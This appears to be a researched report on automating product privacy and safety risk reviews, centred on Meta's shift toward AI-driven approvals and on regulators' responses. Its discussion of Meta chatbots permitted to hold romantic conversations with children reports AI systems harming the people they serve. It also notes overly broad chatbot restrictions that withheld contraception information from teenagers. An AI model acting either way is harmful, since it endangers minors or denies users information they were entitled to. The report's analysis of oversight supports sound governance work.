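# Automating safety and risk review in product development: which decisions should stay with people

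## What a product risk review is and how AI came to decide some of them

In a product risk review, a company checks before launch whether a change to a product could cause privacy, safety, security or legal harm, and decides on what conditions the change may ship. The change can be a new app, a new feature, or a small alteration to how an existing feature uses people's data. Traditionally, specialists do this work. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, a commentary by the US privacy campaign group EPIC, describes human reviewers who weigh legal, ethical, privacy and cybersecurity risks, and who need to know who will use the product and whom it will affect. They review the work of the product team, which builds the change and wants to launch it.

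Companies now give part of this work to AI, because AI-assisted development produces changes faster than people can review them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is this report's main example. Reporters have obtained some of its internal documents, its executives have responded publicly, and a US regulator's order sets out part of what its reviews must contain.

### One feature, from intake form to monitoring

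Suppose a messaging app's product team wants to let teenagers share their live location with friends. The team first fills in an intake form, describing what the feature does, what data it collects, who will see the data and how long the company will keep it. Every later stage of the review depends on these answers. If the team forgets to mention that strangers can send friend requests, the reviewer may never learn of it.

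The next step is to sort proposed changes by risk. A new button colour needs almost no review, but a feature that uses minors' locations needs a close one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has imposed a rule for this sorting on Meta. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), a product presents a "material risk" if, for example, it is entirely new, is directed to minors, or involves health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information, so the location feature would qualify.

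In the analysis, the reviewer works out what could go wrong. An adult might pose as a classmate, or a teenager might turn on location sharing for one evening and forget to turn it off. The reviewer then sets safeguards that the product must have before launch. Sharing must be off by default, expire after an hour, and work only between people who have both confirmed that they know each other. Some risk remains even with these safeguards, because a real friend can also misuse a location. This is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

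Before launch, the team must prove that the product contains the planned safeguards, for instance by running a test that shows sharing switches off automatically. Launch approval comes next, and the FTC's order gives three possible outcomes: approval, approval if the team adopts certain safeguards, and rejection. After launch, the company monitors complaints and misuse, and reopens the review if the feature changes. Meta's *Privacy progress update* lists issues management and incident management alongside risk review as parts of the programme.

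A review can fail by missing a risk, which means approving a harmful change, or by raising a false alarm, which means flagging or holding back a harmless one. People notice false alarms quickly because delayed product teams complain. A missed risk can stay hidden for months, and it never enters the review's record if nobody traces the harm back to the launch decision.

The share of approvals that prove sound can make a reviewer look better than it is. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 changes are truly risky, a base rate of 2%. The reviewer flags 50 changes, and 16 of those are risky. Its recall, the share of risky changes that it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged changes that are risky, is 16 out of 50, or 32%. It raises 34 false alarms and misses four risky changes. The company could still truthfully report that 99.6% of its approvals were sound, because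 946 of the 950 changes the reviewer let through were harmless, but a reviewer that approved every change unread would score 98% on the same measure.

### Four jobs for a machine

Software can gather facts for a review by reading the design document and the code for the location feature and filling in the intake form. It can recommend the one-hour limit, which a person then adopts or rejects. It can block the launch until the team meets a condition or a person reviews it. It can also give "automatic approval", which means the feature ships without a person reviewing it first.

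These jobs differ in what happens after a mistake. A person can still correct a wrong fact or a poor recommendation. A wrong block delays a team, but the team has every reason to ask for escalation, which means passing the case from the automated system to a human reviewer. No one is due to check a wrong approval, so approving is the only job that makes the machine the final decision-maker.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine made the decision. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation without checking it has left the decision to the machine, even if the reviewer is formally responsible. When software applies a rule that people wrote in advance, it exercises no judgement of its own, but no person looks at the particular feature before it ships. Much of the argument about Meta is over whether that counts as a machine deciding.

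### The reviews that the FTC required of Meta

Facebook, as the company was then called, had been under an FTC order on its handling of personal information since 2012. An investigation began after the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. In 2019 the US government filed a complaint alleging that Facebook had violated the order. The complaint alleged that the company had misrepresented how far users could control their data and what third parties could obtain, and had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address the risks. A federal court approved a settlement in April 2020. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that it had agreed to pay $5 billion and fundamentally change its approach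 to privacy.

The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* attributes Meta's duty to review every new or modified product to the 2020 order, though news reports often trace the reviews to 2012. Under the 2020 order, before Meta implements any new or modified product, service or practice, it must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards in place, and whether users receive enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. It must also record its decision. For anything that presents a material risk, Meta must write a fuller statement, which must include the known safeguards it chose not to adopt and the reason for rejecting each.

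The order also requires outside checks. Every quarter a compliance officer must send the chief executive and an independent assessor a report listing all the privacy decisions made. The assessor examines the whole programme every two years, for twenty years, and may not base any finding primarily on what Meta's management asserts. If Meta revises a safeguard during a two-year period, the assessor must evaluate the revised version separately. A switch from human to automated review seems to count as such a revision.

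The review clause does not require a person to carry out the review, and elsewhere the order requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risk. Automation is therefore not a breach on its face. But in a material-risk case, the company must explain in writing why it passed over each alternative safeguard, and it is harder to see how an instant answer to a questionnaire could satisfy that duty by itself.

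The order is also narrower than Meta's current programme. It protects personal information, and "integrity" in the order means protecting data from corruption or falsification. Meta uses "integrity" internally as the category for violent content and the spread of falsehoods. A change to a recommendation algorithm that pushed distressing videos at teenagers could therefore raise a serious integrity risk in Meta's sense but fall largely outside the FTC's review clause.

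### The internal documents of 2025

The first sign of change had more to do with authority than with AI. In February 2025, Huang's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* reported on an internal post seen by the technology news site The Information. Privacy teams would have less power to delay launches, and product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to launch. Meta was moving the acceptance of residual risk from the reviewers to the product teams.

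On 31 May, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) gave a fuller account, based on internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR. Until then, human evaluators had conducted almost all of the company's privacy and integrity reviews, and updates could not reach billions of users without their approval. Meta now planned to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. According to a slide on the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that identified the risk areas and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team would verify that it had met those requirements.

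Human review would no longer happen by default, but it would remain available for projects that involved new risks or where the team wanted more feedback. NPR reported that the product team would decide whether to request it. The documents also indicated that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, youth risk and integrity. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the European Union. A current employee told NPR that the roll-out had been speeding up through April and May.

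The 90% figure is the upper limit of what Meta planned to automate, measured as a share of risk assessments, which examine what the company builds. A similar but separate figure has circulated for content moderation, the review of what users post. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports a plan to have language models handle more than 90% of moderation work for some types of content.

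Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. It gave Fortune (2025) a similar statement and neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's report.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected because of the incentives product teams face. He told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta does not evaluate them primarily on privacy but does evaluate product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen similar self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks. He saw room to streamline the reviews through automation but thought their quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public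 policy at Facebook and now runs the consultancy Anchor Change, was more favourable. She thought automated flagging could cut duplicated effort and that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because people can only do so much. She also said the systems need human checks.

The unnamed sources were harsher. A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore higher risks. Another former employee thought the change was close to self-defeating, since outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. A current employee close to the process called it "fairly irresponsible" because reviewers provide the human view of how things go wrong. These people know the work, though some may also have had jobs at stake. None of them offered a count of harms under the old process or the new one, and the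 roll-out, only weeks old, was too recent for a comparison. Krieger's argument holds up best because it doesn't depend on data about the AI. If the product team fills in the questionnaire, checks its own compliance and decides whether to call a human reviewer, then people with a motive to launch control both the information that goes into the review and the checks that follow.

### Who decides, by Meta's own accounts

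Meta soon went further than its first reply. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" in a discussion covered in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He said Meta had looked at the decisions it was already making, worked out which parts people could write down ahead of time, and had a system apply those parts. He gave the example of a new product going through a set of human-written data deletion rules before a final human review. Anything the system flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a person.

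Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He also named the areas where the process would apply first, including youth protection and AI governance. In NPR's account, Meta was still considering whether to include those two.

His denial is accurate if "deciding" means exercising judgement, but it fits less well with Meta's other disclosures. Meta says it audits automated decisions on projects that no person assessed, which means that some projects go without human assessment. His example ends in a human review, but in the process described on NPR's slide, such a review is the exception. It matters little to the teenager whose location leaks whether a language model or a human-written rule approved the feature, because in both cases nobody who might have spotted the problem reviewed it. Human-written rules do have one advantage, which is that an outsider with access could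 read them and see what they leave out.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, describes an internal memo from Protti that Business Insider had seen. Protti wrote that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process had made Meta's compliance more accurate and reliable, and that the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas. A spokesperson confirmed the cuts, and although Meta gave no number, press reports put it above 100. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing insiders, adds that most of those who lost their jobs reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. It also reports that AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them later, while people still review high-risk or novel ones.

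The cuts are weak evidence about AI in particular. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a commentary for compliance professionals, points out that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation, not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. Routine streamlining of manual processes might explain much of the reduction. The commentary also notes that the affected teams appear to be those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement.

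In Meta's most recent full account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Protti writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and has turned its privacy review into a company-wide programme "with AI at its core". The system pre-fills intake documents, brings up the relevant requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems while the team is still building. (Meta also has an automated reviewer for code changes, called RADAR.) Meta aims to make manual processes the fallback rather than the default. In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check it for accuracy, provide ongoing oversight and concentrate on novel, high-impact problems.

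| Account | What the automated system does | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| NPR's documents, May 2025 | Gives an instant decision with requirements | The product team verifies them; specialists review some projects, not by default |
| Sherman, 2025 | Applies rules that people wrote | Specialists take flagged cases and cases the rules do not cover |
| The Week, October 2025 | Reviews low-risk updates | Specialists audit these later, and review high-risk or novel cases themselves |
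| Protti, March 2026 | Does a first pass in most cases | Experts "double-check", at a stage he does not specify |

Protti's text allows two readings of the last row. If experts double-check every first pass before launch, the AI only makes recommendations, and Meta has retreated a long way from its 2025 plan. If they check a sample after launch, little has changed except the wording. The number of reviews makes the second reading more likely. "Tens of thousands" of reviews a year means at least 20,000, so if Meta reached the 90% ceiling, at least 18,000 decisions a year, or about 50 a day, would get no human review by default. A company that has just cut its review staff and wants manual work to be the fallback is unlikely to be reading all of those before launch.

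Protti claims faster and more accurate reviews and "dramatically better outcomes", but gives no figures. He does not report in his post what share of changes ship on automatic approval, how low risk is defined, how many missed risks and false alarms there were under the old and new systems, or how large the audits were and what they found. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell a good system from a bad one, as the 99.6% in the invented example shows.

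In 2026, hackers exploited an AI support chatbot that Meta had released to help people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. According to The Decoder, a bug meant that the system never checked whether the email address a person supplied belonged to the account, and hackers compromised at least 20,225 accounts over nearly seven weeks. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a higher New York Times figure of about 34,000 affected accounts and adds that Meta paused only that recovery tool. Pre-launch reviews are meant to catch this kind of flaw, but neither article establishes whether a person reviewed the tool, a machine approved it, or a later change introduced the bug.

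### The regulators' responses

The FTC does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether an automated decision counts as the privacy review its order requires. The assessor's reports to the FTC ought to cover the change to automated decisions. In October 2025 the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), a US advocacy group, pressed the FTC to enforce the review duty on different grounds, in a letter about Meta's AI chatbots and advertising.

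The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to carry out "suitable and sufficient" assessments of the risks of illegal content and of harm to children on their services. In June 2025, a group of charities and experts wrote to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, asking it to declare that an assessment produced wholly or mainly by automation would not normally meet that standard (Molly Rose Foundation, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act*, 2025).

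The signatories went beyond NPR's report in two ways. They wrote that Meta intended to automate assessments in areas such as child safety, when NPR had written only that it was considering this, and they treated Meta's internal reviews of product changes as the service-wide assessments that the Act requires. Meta replied, in The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025), that the letter deliberately misstated its approach, and that its experts had built a tool to help teams identify when legal and policy requirements apply to a product. By that description, the tool only gathers facts and makes recommendations, a smaller role than the "instant decision" that Sherman confirmed.

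Ofcom did not adopt the campaigners' rule. It told the press that services should disclose who completed, reviewed and approved each assessment, and that those members of staff must sign it (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*). Ten days later, two Ofcom executives explained that platforms may use AI to help complete the assessments as long as people remain accountable for the process (Figueiredo, 2025, *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*). Ofcom's statements establish who is accountable for an assessment, but not how closely the person who signs it must have looked at it.

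Ofcom has since found fault with some platforms' risk assessments and, according to Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), asked 11 platforms to revisit theirs. The public cannot easily check Meta's assessments. When someone requested details from the company's children's risk assessments under freedom of information law, Ofcom confirmed that it held relevant information but declined to release it (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

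## Choosing which decisions AI may make

Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, but it has not published how it identifies them. A company that wants to automate reviews has to write down first which decisions qualify, and "low risk" is a poor criterion because nobody knows that a change is low-risk until someone has reviewed it. Narrower questions about the decision are easier to apply: how bad the worst outcome is, whether the company can undo it, whether there are many past cases with known outcomes, whether an explicit rule settles the answer, and whether the reviewer is establishing a fact or accepting a residual risk on behalf of other people.

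### Five tests for delegating a decision

The worst plausible outcome matters more than the typical one, because a reviewer that handles thousands of changes will get some wrong and nobody can choose which. Suppose a machine wrongly approves one change in every 1,000. A wrongly approved button colour does little harm, but a wrongly approved feature that reveals where teenagers are may put a child in danger. Machine errors also repeat. A tired human reviewer may miss a flaw on Friday and catch it on Monday, but software that misreads one type of change will probably misread it every time until someone corrects the software. The worst plausible outcome is therefore the total harm from a whole run of similar approvals.

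Some outcomes can't be undone. A company can restore an old colour or stop sharing location data in minutes, but it cannot make a stalker forget an address he has already seen. Data is harder to withdraw than code because copies spread into backups, reports and other teams' datasets. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the fault. Meta could have switched off its faulty Instagram recovery chatbot at any time, yet hackers exploited it for nearly seven weeks.

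Developers need past cases to build an automated reviewer, and auditors need them to check its decisions. Both need to know how those cases turned out, but most review archives hold only decisions. A file of 10,000 approvals shows what reviewers allowed, not what then happened to users. Even when the outcomes are known and none was harmful, some risk may remain. By the statistical "rule of three", if none of *n* similar cases went wrong, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So 300 harmless launches are compatible with a harm rate of 1%. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 harmless launches of the same kind, and a company launching its first medical feature has none of its own to draw on.

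An explicit rule makes a decision easier to hand over because people can check whether the machine applied it correctly. "Delete precise location after 30 days" can be checked this way, but "keep location no longer than a teenager would expect" still needs judgement. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth et al., 2026) describes a software library that Meta already uses to apply explicit rules when its systems read data. The library performs billions of checks a second, which no team of people could do. Some of its modules can block an access, for instance when a system tries to use data for a purpose that the rules do not allow, and others only record it. But a rule covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. If a company exempts all colour changes from review, it will also exempt a change that makes "accept" bright blue and "refuse" pale grey on a consent screen.

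The last test is whether the decision concerns a fact or the acceptability of a risk. Whether a piece of code sends location data to an advertiser is a question of fact, but whether the convenience of location sharing justifies a small remaining chance of stalking is a judgement about how much danger some people should bear so that others can benefit. The people who would bear it take no part in the decision. Someone has to be able to explain that judgement to them, or to a court, and suffer some consequence if it was careless, which a machine cannot do however well it estimates the chance of stalking.

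A good result on one test should not cancel a bad result on another. Thousands of well-documented cases do not make up for a harm the company cannot undo. If the worst outcome is severe or permanent, or if launching means accepting a new residual risk for other people, a person should approve the change. If the worst outcome is mild and reversible but there are few past cases and no clear rule, the machine can make recommendations while the company collects enough outcomes to revisit the question.

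### The power to block without the power to waive

These tests lead to a division of powers often called asymmetric authority. The machine may block a launch, add a safeguard or escalate the case to a person, but only a person may waive a safeguard or accept residual risk. In the location-sharing example, the machine may require sharing to expire after an hour. If the product team wants eight hours because users find the short limit annoying, a person has to approve the change and write down why.

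The main reason to let AI add restrictions but not remove them, as with approvals, is that a team will appeal a wrong block but not a wrong waiver. Product teams also learn which answers on a form get them through review. If AI can only add restrictions, a carefully worded form may avoid a new safeguard but cannot remove one that people have already imposed.

Read strictly, this would rule out automatic approval, since almost every launch carries some residual risk. People can avoid that problem by accepting the risk of a narrow class of changes in advance. A named executive might sign a statement that colour changes may ship without review, except on consent, payment and safety screens. The machine then only has to check whether a change belongs to the class, which is a question of fact. The statement needs an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to look at what happened before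 renewing it. On this view, Rob Sherman's claim that AI makes no risk decisions at Meta is fair where people have defined the class precisely, but not where the machine has to judge whether an unfamiliar feature is similar enough to familiar ones.

Asymmetric authority has a weakness because restrictions can hurt people too. Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026) describes the rules that Meta adopted for its chatbots' conversations with teenagers after public criticism. From September 2025, the rules banned sexual content, advice on sexual health (including puberty, contraception and consent), and any information that would help a user obtain an abortion. People wrote those rules, but a machine free to add safeguards could easily produce the same result, and a 15-year-old who doesn't get an answer about contraception is much less likely to complain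 than a product team trying to meet a launch date. The case for letting machines add restrictions depends on someone challenging the wrong ones. A person should therefore also decide on any safeguard that would take useful information or a service away from users.

### Six changes

The table applies the tests to six invented changes. The answers are judgements, and a detail of the product could alter any of them.

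| Change | Worst plausible outcome | Can the company undo it? | Past cases and rules | What approval involves | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button colour on a settings page | Some users cannot read the label | Yes, in minutes | Many cases; contrast rules settle it | Finding a fact | Machine |
| New field in a server log | The log captures passwords or private messages | Partly, because copies spread | Many cases; a list of permitted fields settles most | Finding a fact, if the field is on the list | Machine for listed fields, a person for the rest |
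| Using location data to suggest friends | A stalker finds a victim | No | Few cases for this purpose; rules cover storage only | Accepting a residual risk | A person |
| Ranking change in a video feed | The feed pushes self-harm videos at vulnerable teenagers | The code yes, the harm no | Many cases, but few records of harm | Finding a fact, if people have set limits | Machine within those limits, a person beyond them |
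| Chatbot for teenagers | Sexualised conversations, or bad advice in a suicidal crisis | No | Few cases; rules cannot anticipate open conversation | Accepting a residual risk | A senior person |
| Symptom checker | It tells someone having a heart attack to rest | No | Few cases at first; medical rules cover part of it | Accepting a residual risk | A senior person, with clinical advice |

Log fields are often trivial. The AI can approve a field that records how long a page took to load, for example, without human review. But a field called "notes" might contain anything a user typed, and the AI can't tell from the name alone, so it should escalate the decision to a person.

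The ranking change is the hardest row to judge. A large platform constantly adjusts its ranking and tests many of the changes on a small share of users first, so it has plenty of past cases. But it tends to measure clicks and viewing time. If it has rarely measured distress, it has few past cases where the relevant outcome is known. One workable arrangement is for people to set limits in advance, for example that no change may increase the share of self-harm videos shown to under-18s, and for the machine to block any change that exceeds them. People would still need to review harms that no limit covers.

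In the rows that end with a person, the machine can still gather facts, recommend safeguards and block the launch.

### What AI has been shown to do

There is reasonable evidence that large language models help people write better risk assessments. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 practitioners who build consumer AI products and are not privacy experts. They randomly gave half a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the other half a static worksheet with the same steps. Each participant assessed one of two imagined products, an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that chooses the audience for a post. They had 25 minutes to describe three privacy risks and 15 minutes to propose safeguards. Thirteen privacy experts rated the results on a six-point scale without knowing whether each participant had used the tool or the worksheet.

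The experts rated the LLM group's work higher on every measure. They gave the relevance of its risks an average of 5.09, against 4.06 for the worksheet group, and their severity 5.46, against 4.49. On average, they slightly agreed that the LLM group's proposed safeguards would deal with the risks (4.37, where 4 means "slightly agree") but slightly disagreed that the worksheet group's would (3.35, where 3 means "slightly disagree").

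The tool deliberately left work to its users, who had to rate the relevance and severity of each suggested risk before they could include it. For safeguards, it gave them questions to think about instead of ready answers. The gain therefore came from people working with a model. Lee and colleagues had no group in which the model wrote the assessment alone and none in which privacy experts wrote it, so the experiment cannot show that a model could replace the users or the experts. It also did not measure missed risks, because each participant described three risks and the experts judged only those. Automatic approval depends on recall, and this design comes closer to measuring precision.

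Two smaller results bear on who should accept residual risk. Participants thought their safeguards were effective for 56 of the 72 risks they identified (78%), while the experts' average rating on the equivalent question was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that builders are more confident in their own safeguards than specialists are. In Meta's process, the builders verify the safeguards. The LLM group also found its tool no more useful or usable than the worksheet group found the worksheet, so people may not be able to tell from using a tool whether it improves their work. Some participants worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

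*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested models without a person in the loop, though on privacy policies, which are much tidier than product proposals. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a series of tasks, each on ten policies. In one task, the models labeled the passages that describe what data a company collects and what it shares with third parties. Compared with labels from human experts, the models' recall was about 71% for both kinds of passage, and their precision was 82% for collection and 91% for sharing.

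Recall of 71% is useful when a model assists a human reviewer, but it would be alarming if the model made the approval decision. If the labels had been risks, the models would have missed 29 of every 100. However, the human experts also disagreed with one another when they made the reference labels, and Aryal and colleagues conclude that using the better model was comparable to adding one more human labeller. The models were from January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

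The differences between tasks are more informative than any single score because the models did better where the rules were explicit, which fits the test about explicit rules. When the models checked whether a policy contained the disclosures required by Article 13 of the EU's data protection law, which is close to working through a list, they scored between 85% and 94% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When they looked for statements that contradict each other, they had no such list, and only 18 of the 120 contradictions they reported were real. The best combination of model and prompt reached a precision of 26%, with a prompt that defined a contradiction. With a vaguer prompt, the same model reported more than twice as many contradictions, and 9% of them were real.

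Fifteen of the 18 real contradictions were each found by only one combination of model and prompt. A company using one model with one prompt would have missed most of them without knowing it. The two older, specialised tools found none, so the language models were still an improvement. Aryal and colleagues recommend using conventional software for straightforward rules and language models for passages that need interpretation.

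### Social risks, consistency and scale

The privacy group EPIC thinks AI is the wrong tool for any risk assessment. In its commentary, Calli Schroeder and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji argue that a reviewer has to understand the society in which a product will operate, including uses its designers never intended. Their example is Facebook's advertising system, which let advertisers choose racial groups when targeting housing ads. A reviewer had to know about housing discrimination to see the problem, because nothing was technically broken. They also argue that AI recognises and repeats patterns, so it can only imitate earlier assessments, while much of the purpose of an assessment is to find new risks. They add that a model trained on Meta's own record would learn to approve whatever Meta had approved before.

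EPIC's objection goes too far as a claim about what AI can do. Some participants in the Privy experiment used the model to find risks they had overlooked, and one said they recognised such risks on sight but would not have thought of them alone. The training data of current language models also includes a great deal about housing discrimination. But the experiment does not show that a model can discover a kind of harm nobody had described before, because Privy's designers had given the model a list of 12 known types of privacy risk and examples from 23 product concepts. The model matched known kinds of harm to an unfamiliar product, which is valuable and probably covers much of what ordinary reviews need. EPIC's objection still applies to the first product of its kind.

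The argument about Meta's record is strong against an AI reviewer trained on past approvals, because the training data would include every missed risk, labelled as safe. It is weaker if the reviewer applies written rules, which people can correct. Meta says that people "make the rules" for how the company uses and oversees AI. But those rules come from the same leadership as the past approvals, and if a rule is bad, applying it perfectly will still lead to bad approvals.

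The case for automating review rests on consistency and scale. *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*, Digital Watch's summary of the company's announcement, lists consistent application of privacy and safety standards among the system's aims. Human reviewers vary, so two of them may reach different conclusions about the same feature, and a product team may learn which one to ask. A machine can also review small changes that no person would have had time for, so for many changes the fair comparison is between automated review and no review at all.

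Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, offer some evidence that commercial language models agree with one another more than people do when judging privacy. They asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate how private 250 pieces of writing were, from blog posts to medical questions, on a scale of one to five. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The people scored 0.39, the seven commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 0.84, and the smallest open models scored 0.13. Part of the gap between people and the commercial models may come from the method, because each model's rating was an average of five attempts while each person rated a text once. The people were also members of the public, and trained reviewers who share a rulebook would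 presumably agree more.

Agreement is useful only if the shared answer is right. The models came close to the average human rating but matched individual people's ratings much less well. This is a problem for risk review because the person at risk is often unusual. A post that mentions a favourite café is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner. If several models miss the same risks, a company that uses one model to check another will also get less protection than it expects. More reassuringly, the models tended to rate texts as more private than people did. Under asymmetric authority, an error in that direction leads to an unnecessary escalation, which takes time but can be corrected.

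### If the machine is more accurate, should it decide?

Supporters of automation can accept most of this and still argue that the purpose of review is to prevent harm. In their view, if a machine misses fewer harmful changes than people do, keeping people in charge on principle means accepting extra harm.

The argument for using the more accurate reviewer is sound for questions of fact. If software is better than people at detecting whether a feature sends location data to an advertiser, a company should use the software and stop asking people to read the code for that purpose. But the comparison has to weigh misses by how bad they are. Suppose people miss 20 of every 100 risky changes and the software misses 10. If the people's 20 are all minor privacy slips, while the software's 10 include a chatbot that sexualises children, the software's result is worse even though it misses fewer changes.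 Severe harms are so rare that most companies will have little data on them.

Even a perfect forecast of residual risk does not settle whether to accept it. If a company knew that a feature would lead to three cases of stalking a year, it would still have to decide whether to launch it. Where people can estimate the harm from past cases, they can set the acceptable level once and let the machine compare each feature with it, which is a way of accepting a class of risks in advance. For the first chatbot aimed at teenagers, there would be little evidence for the estimate, and the machine would be approving or rejecting a risk that nobody had actually judged.

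A sharper reply is that people approve terrible things too. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots (*Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, 2025; detailed report in Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and had been removed.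 He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Qualified people from several disciplines carried out this review, the kind critics of automation want to keep, and it failed badly. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a decision is safe. But the fault was in the approved standards, and an automated reviewer that checked each chatbot against them would also have found the romantic conversations compliant, and more consistently than any person would.

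Later court documents suggest that Meta employees had seen the danger. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to build a product that let adults create romantic AI characters under 18. The global head of safety, Antigone Davis, agreed that staff should push to block this. That March, employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. The state alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, overrode its integrity staff. Meta disputes this and accuses the attorney general of picking documents selectively. Stone said that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to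 younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg.

If the state's account is right, a better detector would have changed little, because staff had already spotted the risk and leadership had accepted it. A machine might usefully have added a block that someone could lift only by giving their name and a written reason. The case also shows why it matters that a person accepts the risk. The attorney general could obtain the staff's emails, establish when they objected, and ask a court to hold the company responsible on the basis of those objections. An automated system could keep a fuller log than people do, but if it had accepted the risk, the log would contain no one's reasons, and everyone involved could more easily say that the decision had not been theirs.

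### What the law leaves to people

None of the main laws on these assessments forbids automatic approval outright. They put duties on the company, and sometimes on a named role within it, but mostly let the company choose how to meet them.

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers uses of personal data that are likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Before such a use begins, the company must assess its necessity, risks and safeguards, and seek advice from its data protection officer if it has one. If the risk would remain high without further measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator first. Software can draft all of this. But a system that approved a high-risk use of location data before the officer could advise would be hard to reconcile with Article 35. The article does not cover a change to a button's colour,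 so the company may automate that approval. Article 22, the GDPR's better-known limit on automated decisions, applies to decisions about an individual, such as refusing someone a loan, and does not normally cover the decision to launch a feature.

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant, but both apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who must judge it. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. This duty does not cover the company's decision to launch the product. An automated risk reviewer would not usually be a high-risk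 system itself, so Article 14 would not oblige a company to have a person oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has delayed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

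Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic" risks of their services, including illegal content and harm to minors. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A major ranking change or a chatbot for teenagers built into a social network could well qualify. The article does not require a person to write the assessment, but Article 41 requires each platform to have compliance officers who are independent of its operations. It also requires the platform's management body to approve the policies for handling these risks at least once a year. The law makes the management body answerable for the policies but does not prevent a machine from applying them to individual changes.

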